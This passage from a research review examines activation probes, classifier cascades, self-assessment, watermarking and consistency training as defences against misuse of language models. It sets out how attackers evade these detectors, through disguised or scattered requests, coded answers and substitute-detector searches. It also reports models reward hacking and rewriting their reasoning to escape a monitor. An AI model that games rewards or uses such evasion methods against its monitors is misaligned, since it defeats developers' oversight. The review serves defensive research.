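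Strong attacks overcame the additional weights in both models. In the smaller model, these weights still pushed the score in the right direction, but the attack's overall effect on the activations was far larger. In the larger model, the strongest attack also reduced the weights' own contribution by about 65%. Under that attack, the probes caught none of the 60 cases tested in each model, although many of the answers were clearly harmful. These figures are a worst case, because the attacker had full access to the model and the probes and could supply numerical inputs that match no real text.

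The case study examined only one trained model of each size and had no control models given similar training without the defence. It therefore cannot show that the defence caused the alignment with the probes, or that a second training run would produce the same pattern. The two models also responded differently to strong attacks, but one model of each size is too few to tell whether size was the reason.

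### Acting on alarms without rewarding silence

A developer can use a detector during training without rewarding the model for a low score. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes this for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, for instance by finding the answer key. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts by three leading open models on three benchmarks. It computed a direction for the behaviour from the difference between average activations on simple synthetic code examples. The internet texts that activated this direction most strongly were about cheating and gaming a metric, which suggests that it represents more than a quirk of the code. The resulting probes caught some cases missed by language-model monitors that read the models' written reasoning.

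Goodfire suggests using the probes to pause runs while a hack is in progress, and to find broken or impossible tasks so developers can fix them before training continues. The company is still researching how well this would reduce reward hacking or keep models from learning it.

Fixing a task is safer than penalising the model's activations because it removes the incentive to cheat. If a test accepts a fake solution, the solution still earns a reward under a penalty on flagged activations, and the model now has an incentive to hide it too. Once the test rejects the fake, neither cheating nor hiding it earns anything. The case for pausing is less clear. If a developer discards the paused attempts and trains on the rest, the only cheating that gets rewarded is the cheating the probe missed.

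Penalising a model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, can also backfire. Cundy and Gleave cite work by Baker and colleagues, who penalised reasoning that revealed a plan to reward hack and found that the model changed its reasoning to avoid triggering the monitor. Activations may be harder to suppress than text, because a model can leave a sentence out of its reasoning without changing much else, while the activations that a probe reads may be part of how the model carries out the hack. However, the stress tests suggest that this protection is limited.

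OpenAI uses activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring, and *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) says that part of the company's approach is to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to obfuscate or evade. In a statement quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI also names activation monitoring as a possible alternative to reading a model's reasoning, and admits "real uncertainty" about whether its models will remain monitorable as they become more capable. If written reasoning becomes less reliable, developers will depend more on probes, and a mistake that ruins the probes will do more harm.

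### The case for keeping some detectors out of training

The main reason to keep a detector out of training is that passing it then remains evidence that a model is honest. Suppose that out of 100 runs, a training method would produce 70 honest models, 28 dishonest models that the detector catches, and 2 dishonest models that it misses. A developer who uses the detector only as a final test, and starts again whenever it flags a model, ends up with an undetected dishonest model 2 times in 72, or 2.8%. Starting again removes the models the detector catches but leaves the ratio of honest models to undetected dishonest ones at 70 to 2.

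Training against the detector acts on the 28 visible failures instead. If half of them become honest and half learn to hide, the developer ends up with a hidden failure 16 times in 100. More generally, let $a$ be the share of honest models, $v$ the share of visible failures and $h$ the share of hidden ones, so that $a+v+h=1$. If a fraction $f$ of the visible failures learn to hide and the rest become honest, training against the detector gives fewer hidden failures than starting again only if

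$$h+fv<\frac{h}{a+h},\qquad\text{which simplifies to}\qquad f<\frac{h}{a+h}.$$

In the example, at least 97% of the visible failures would have to become honest answers. Cundy and Gleave's best results suggest that training with a detector can make most answers honest, but 8% of the trained model's answers were still lies.

This calculation favours keeping the detector out of training, but it leaves out the cost of another training run, which may be too expensive for a very large model. It also assumes that the method produces an honest model reasonably often. If nearly every run visibly failed, the developer would have to change something, and a highly accurate detector might be the best available guide to what to change. Refusing to use it in training could then mean never getting an honest model.

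The calculation also assumes that the developer does not adjust the training method in response to alarms. In practice, developers will, and each adjustment lets some information about the detector into training. A few changes based on understanding what went wrong probably do little damage, but trying hundreds of variations until the alarms stop is closer to training against the detector, with the developer doing the search instead of the training algorithm.

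A reasonable compromise is to train against one detector and keep another for testing, so Cundy and Gleave recommend additional held-out monitoring. But the second detector has to fail in different ways from the first. Gupta and Jenner found that evasion of one averaging probe carried over to others of similar design, and the models that McGuinness and colleagues trained could evade probes for properties that played no part in training. A second linear probe on the same layer may therefore miss the same harm as the first. Independent review of a sample of the model's answers, including ones that no detector flagged, does not depend on the activations. It is slow and expensive, and reviewers can miss well-disguised harm, but it can reveal that the model is still misbehaving after every probe has stopped flagging harm.

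## Defences that make detectors harder to evade

Developers can make evasion harder by combining detectors, hiding part of a detector from attackers, or training the model so that a disguised request produces nearly the same activations as a plain one. Results for these defences are hard to compare because some researchers tested them against attackers who adapted to the defence, while others used only fixed sets of attacks.

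### When a second detector helps

Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of harmful requests, and a company blocks any request that either of them flags. A harmful request then gets through only if both detectors miss it. If their misses are independent, this happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If they miss exactly the same requests, it happens 20% of the time, and the second detector adds nothing. More generally, for detectors with miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between their misses, the joint miss rate is

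$$m_1m_2+\rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

In this example, a correlation of 0.5 gives a joint miss rate of 12%.

Detectors that work in quite different ways can still share misses, because the same requests may be hard for both. Suppose three quarters of harmful requests are plain, and each detector misses 5% of them. The other quarter are disguised, and each detector misses 65% of those. Each detector still misses 20% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, together they miss

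$$0.75\times0.05^2+0.25\times0.65^2\approx 10.8\%$$

of harmful requests. An attacker who disguises every request gets 42% of them past both detectors.

In the Gemini study, the selected probe missed 42.46% of requests rewritten as stories, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.65%. Used together, they would miss 8.8% if their misses were independent, but could miss as many as 20.65% if the probe missed every request that Flash missed.

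A second detector also adds false alarms. If each detector flags 1% of harmless requests, the pair may flag up to 2%. To bring the total back to 1%, the developer has to raise the thresholds, and each detector then misses more attacks. A cascade partly avoids this problem because the second detector can clear requests that the first one flagged.

### Sending uncertain requests to a language model

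Kramár and colleagues built a cascade with two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, on the probe's score $s$:

$$\text{verdict}=\begin{cases}\text{pass} & \text{if } s\le\tau_1\\ \text{ask the language model} & \text{if } \tau_1<s<\tau_2\\ \text{flag} & \text{if } s\ge\tau_2.\end{cases}$$

The probe classifies the clear cases and passes the rest to the language model. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more requests to the language model and uses more compute.

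When the selected probe deferred about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weighted error was lower than for either the probe (2.64%) or Flash (2.04%) alone. A cascade of the two could beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. Past a certain point, deferring more cases increased the error, so the probe must have been right about some requests that Flash got wrong. Pairing the probe with Flash also worked better than pairing it with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost.

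The size of the improvement is uncertain. The error bars of most versions of the cascade overlap, and the researchers chose the best version by its results on the test data, which probably makes it look slightly better than it would on new data.

The weighted error also covers nine kinds of text at once, so it can fall without much improvement on disguised requests. A cascade misses a harmful request either when the probe confidently passes it or when the probe defers and the language model passes it:

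$$\text{miss rate}=P(s\le\tau_1)+P(\tau_1<s<\tau_2\ \text{and the language model passes it}).$$

The language model cannot reduce the first term, because it never receives those requests. Suppose 30% of disguised requests score below $\tau_1$, another 30% score between the thresholds, and the language model misses 20% of the requests it receives. The cascade then misses 36% of the disguised requests, whereas the language model alone would miss 20%.

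Lowering $\tau_1$ reduces the problem and requires more computation, but it doesn't block more users. The threshold may have to be very low, though. A cascade that used Karne's harm direction and sent a tenth of harmless traffic to a language model would still fail to send it half of the indirect requests that the monitored model answered. A company could at least measure the problem by sending the language model a random sample of the requests that the probe passes, but harmful requests are so rare that the sample would have to be large.

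### Judging the question and the answer together

An earlier version of Anthropic's system used one classifier for the request and another for the answer. Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, got past it by scattering a request through harmless material or having the model answer in coded terms. In the baking example, an answer about leaving "the mixture" in "the warm box" reveals little unless the classifier also reads the user's question about bread.

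Cunningham and colleagues tried a single classifier that reads the whole exchange, checking the request first and then continuing to check as the model writes its answer. A harmful request split into scattered pieces often becomes recognisable once the model starts putting the pieces back together. Coded answers are also harder to get past the classifier, because it reads them alongside the request.

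Reading everything with a language model made the system 50% more expensive than its predecessor, so the researchers turned to cascades. In the final version, a linear probe follows every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for those exchanges is

$$z=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

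In the Gemini cascade, the language model's decision replaces the probe's. Here, the probe's score still counts after the classifier has read the exchange, so an uncertain classifier result does not automatically cancel a strong signal in the activations.

The red-teamers looked for a single jailbreak that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the questions and those answers had at least half the detail of an unprotected model's. The table gives costs relative to the earlier system.

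| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Real traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

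The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier and refuses one request in 2,000. Anthropic measured that refusal rate by running the system on a month of real traffic without letting it block anything.

The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because the counts are small. At the earlier system's rate, we would expect about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and the chance of finding no more than one would be about 12% if discoveries were independent. At the two-classifier cascade's rate, we would expect 1.7, so finding one is almost no evidence about whether the probe made the system more robust. The results suggest that the probe replaced most of the heavy computation without an obvious loss of protection.

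These red-teamers could adapt only to a limited extent, because they could presumably see when the system blocked an answer and try again, but had no access to its scores or weights. This is a realistic test for a closed service, and a serious one given the 1,736 hours of effort. No jailbreak drew answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. However, the two-classifier cascade had also withstood such jailbreaks in the paid programme, and experts outside the programme later broke it with substantial effort and automated tools. A similar effort might break the final system too.

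A separate analysis of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming supports the idea that probes and text classifiers have different weaknesses. The scores of the probe and a small text classifier were less correlated than the scores of two text classifiers. Averaging the probe's scores with the small classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the scores of the two text classifiers. Less correlated scores don't necessarily mean fewer shared misses, but the averaging result also suggests that the probe and the text classifier have different weaknesses. The researchers tuned the averaging weights on the test data, though equal weights did nearly as well. None of the attackers in these exchanges were adapting to the combined detector, so an attacker who had to get past both might find attacks that both miss.

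Developers can also make classifiers more cautious by blocking requests that score just below the threshold for harm. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models, which also blocks more harmless requests. A margin should help against disguises that lower a request's score slightly, but it does much less against those that bring the score well within the range of ordinary traffic.

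### Asking the model to assess the conversation

Anthropic also uses a detector that needs no separate model. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's answers, asking Claude to assess the conversation. The assessment includes whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence explanation. The system has already stored the intermediate results of processing the conversation, so the assessment takes only a few extra tokens.

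At a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another detector, which may differ from recall. Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful and the stronger classifier correctly flags 600 of them. Self-assessment would flag 468 of those, but the comparison would not show how it did on the other 400. Since June, self-assessment has also found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

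An article on the Chinese news site ifeng, *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), reports that self-assessment added less than 2% to the computation needed to run the model. In a test of four model sizes, recall at 1% false positives rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. When Anthropic removed all examples of fraud from the training data, the model still caught more than 80% of fraud cases. Self-assessment can thus draw on the model's general understanding of harm, an advantage over a probe that has learned only the categories in its training set.

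The weakness of self-assessment is that the same model both answers the request and judges it. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a small moderation model may understand less but is isolated from whatever persuaded the main model to cooperate. A user who convinces Claude that a request is part of legitimate research may also convince it that the conversation is harmless. Self-assessment is therefore likely to miss harmful requests that the model also failed to refuse, even if it shares few misses with a separate classifier.

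Anthropic's test of self-assessment as a live filter suggests that it gives limited protection against determined attackers. According to 凤凰网, the filter cut the attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, stopping about a third of the attacks that would have worked. A live filter shows attackers which messages trigger it, so they can reword a request until it passes.

Anthropic therefore runs self-assessment in the background, where users get no feedback. Every night, the system groups the flags by organisation and sends accounts with several high-priority flags to the safety team. The attacker has already received the harmful answer by then, but repeated misuse becomes hard to hide. In one case, Anthropic found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer. Even a detector that caught 1% of them would have raised more than 1,000 flags. The method would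 do little against somebody who needs only one answer, and it depends on linking requests from the same attacker.

### Detectors with a secret key

Background monitoring hides the detector's verdicts, and activation watermarking also hides the direction that the detector reads. An attacker with a copy of the model can train a substitute that closely reproduces an ordinary probe. Aremu and colleagues instead use a secret key to choose a random direction $w_\ell$ for each monitored layer $\ell$. They then fine-tune the model so that its activations point towards these directions when it gives a harmful answer and away from them when it gives a harmless one. A penalty keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original model.

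The score of a token at position $t$ is the sum of the cosines between its activations and the secret directions:

$$c_t=\sum_{\ell}\frac{h_t^{\ell}\cdot w_{\ell}}{\lVert h_t^{\ell}\rVert\,\lVert w_{\ell}\rVert}.$$

The detector averages these scores over the answer, giving later tokens more weight because harmful answers tend to become more explicit as they go on. It flags the answer if the average exceeds a threshold.

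An attacker who knows the method but not the key can make another watermarked model with a different key and search for prompts that evade its detector. But two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles, so a prompt that evades the substitute detector may not evade the real one.

The table shows the share of harmful answers that each detector missed on Qwen2.5-7B at a 1% false-positive rate. The middle column covers four families of attack that were not designed to evade the detector.

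| Detector | Attacks that ignored the detector | Attack optimised against a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 64–90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | 39–88% | 79% |
| Ordinary activation probe | 33–86% | 93% |
| Activation watermark | 34–68% | 37% |

The fall from 79% to 37% in the last column is impressive, but attackers don't have to use a substitute. The watermark missed 68% of harmful answers when the same search method ignored the detector altogether. An attacker who knew this might simply not bother to adapt. If we compare each detector's worst result, the watermark's lead over the next best is 68% against 88%, which is useful but much less than a halving. (These rates leave out how often each attack gets a harmful answer in the first place, which would also affect an attacker's choice.)

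Testing against several substitute detectors did not obviously help the attacker. Of 1,000 candidate prompts, 16 evaded all four detectors with different keys, and six of those 16 also evaded a fifth. The six-in-16 rate is about the same as with one substitute, although 16 prompts are too few to be confident. Some evasion carries over between keys, perhaps because certain answers barely activate any watermark.

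The results depend on the attacker never learning what the real detector decided. A service that visibly blocked flagged answers would break this assumption, so the method suits silent monitoring better than live filtering. The researchers' attacker also loses as soon as the detector flags one harmful answer. If flags had no consequences, an attacker who sent five different prompts, each with an independent 37% chance of evading the detector, would have about a 90% chance of getting at least one through. But a company that punished users after a single flag would also punish many innocent ones, since the detector flags 1% of harmless answers.

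Replacing the key is also harder than it should be under Kerckhoffs' principle. The model has learned the key's directions, so the company would have to fine-tune it again to change them. Fine-tuning slightly reduced performance on most of the seven benchmarks. The largest drop was 2.2 percentage points, on a coding test. A company may accept that for a small model, but fine-tuning a frontier model again whenever a key leaked would be a considerable burden.

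### Making disguised requests look like plain ones

Watermarking adds a new harm signal to the model, whereas Activation Consistency Training tries to preserve the model's existing response to plain harmful requests. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) pairs each plain request with a disguised version that the original model would answer. The new model is trained to produce the same activations on the disguised request as the original model produced on the plain one.

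The two versions usually have no words in common at the end, so the method compares only the formatting tokens that follow the request and open the model's turn. There are about six of these. If $\theta_0$ denotes the original model's weights and $\theta$ those of the model in training, the penalty is

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\lVert h_{\theta}(x_{\text{disguised}})_{\ell,t}-h_{\theta_0}(x_{\text{plain}})_{\ell,t}\big\rVert^2,$$

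where the sums run over all layers and the shared tokens. A similar penalty on harmless prompts discourages the model from changing its ordinary behaviour. Around 100 harmful pairs and 100 harmless prompts were enough to train each model.

Shah and colleagues tested the method against unusually persistent attackers. For each defended model, they trained a separate attacker model by trial and error and gave it up to 40 attempts at each harmful request. The table shows the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded. The table also includes, for comparison, a method that trains the model to reproduce the original model's written reasoning and answer to the plain request.

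| Model | No defence | Trained on written output | Trained on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 57% | 33% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 15% | 0% |

This is some of the best evidence for any defence in this area, because the attackers adapted to the defended models and had many tries. But the attackers were fairly weak, since each was a 7-billion-parameter model that practised on 15 requests, and none could use the defended model's weights to calculate an attack. Stronger attackers might succeed much more often.

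The defence did worse against prompt injection, where trained attackers still succeeded in 37% to 96% of cases. On Qwen3-8B, fixed collections of injections succeeded at most 2.7% of the time, while an attacker trained on the defended model succeeded 59% of the time, so testing with only the fixed collections would have made the defence look much stronger than it was.

The method may work well against jailbreaks because the refusal is set before the model starts to reason. When the researchers replaced the defended models' reasoning with arguments for answering, models trained on activations still refused at least 98% of the time, whereas most of those trained on written output complied. On two Qwen models, the defence corresponded to a roughly linear shift in the activations. Adding this shift to the original model made it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the defended model largely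 removed the defence. Anyone who can edit the model's activations could therefore undo much of the protection.

These experiments measured whether the model refused, not whether a detector noticed the request. But the training could plausibly help a probe that reads the same few tokens. If the probe's weight vector $w$ has length 1, its scores for the two versions satisfy

$$|w\cdot h_{\text{disguised}}-w\cdot h_{\text{plain}}|\le\lVert h_{\text{disguised}}-h_{\text{plain}}\rVert.$$

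If training makes the model's activations almost identical for the disguised and plain versions of a request, a probe's scores for the two must be almost identical too. The target activations come from the original model, so an existing probe might keep working without retraining. This guarantee doesn't apply to a probe that reads the request's own words, or to any probe when a new kind of disguise leaves the activations far apart.

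Training against jailbreaks also lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 2.7 to 7.9 points. That is a large drop for a general-purpose assistant, especially if a separate detector can provide similar protection without changing the model.

### Reading more of the model's computation

A detector may also become harder to evade if it reads more of what the model computes. Cunningham and colleagues' best probe read every layer, which reduced the attack success rate on their fixed collection to about 1.4%. In Bailey and colleagues' experiments, the attacker lost more accuracy when evading probes on more layers. But a probe that reads every layer still produces a single harm score, so the developer cannot tell which part of a conversation's meaning raised it.

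Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, replace the single score with a set of narrower concepts. Examples include making a threat, creating content and telling somebody to click on something. A classifier reads the outputs of the model's attention mechanism across several layers and estimates which concepts are present at each token the model generates. The developer then combines the concepts into rules. One rule for phishing, which tricks people into revealing information or opening malicious links, flags a conversation if

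$$\text{creating content}\ \wedge\ (\text{asking for a click}\ \vee\ \text{asking for access}\ \vee\ \text{asking for personal information}).$$

Here $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". A bank's assistant that asks for personal information would break this rule only if it was also writing content for somebody. Developers can also change a rule without retraining the classifier, or share it with people who use other models.

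Ordinary probes can confuse a text's topic with its purpose. For instance, a detector trained on hate speech may flag harmless discussions of ethnic cultures because both mention the same groups. The rules address this confusion because they can require something more specific than the topic. Rozenfeld and colleagues report that combining concepts improves precision, and that the classifier can recognise several concepts at the same token even though they trained it on examples of one concept at a time.

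Joining concepts with "and" raises a rule's precision but lowers its recall. Suppose a rule requires two concepts, and the classifier detects each in 90% of the conversations where it occurs but also wrongly reports each in 5% of harmless conversations. If the errors are independent, the rule catches 81% of harmful conversations and flags only 0.25% of harmless ones. An attacker can evade it by hiding only one of the two concepts. Joining concepts with "or" raises recall and makes the rule harder to evade, because the attacker has to hide every concept that would trigger it, but the false alarms from each concept add up.

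The researchers usually let a rule combine concepts from anywhere in the conversation, which could help when harmful intent emerges over several turns. But in a long conversation, the concepts may come from unrelated requests. For example, a user might ask for help with a newsletter in the morning and a bank's login page in the afternoon, and together these could trigger the phishing rule. Requiring the concepts to appear closer together would reduce such false alarms, but it would also make it easier to evade the rule by spreading a harmful task over a longer conversation.

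GAVEL has not yet been tested against adaptive attacks, which Rozenfeld and colleagues leave to future work. If its rules were published, an attacker would know exactly which concepts to hide. Hiding a concept may still be difficult when the harmful output depends on it. For example, a phishing message has to include a request to the victim. A rule based on such a concept would be harder to evade than one based on the wording of the user's prompt, provided the classifier recognises the concept in unfamiliar forms.
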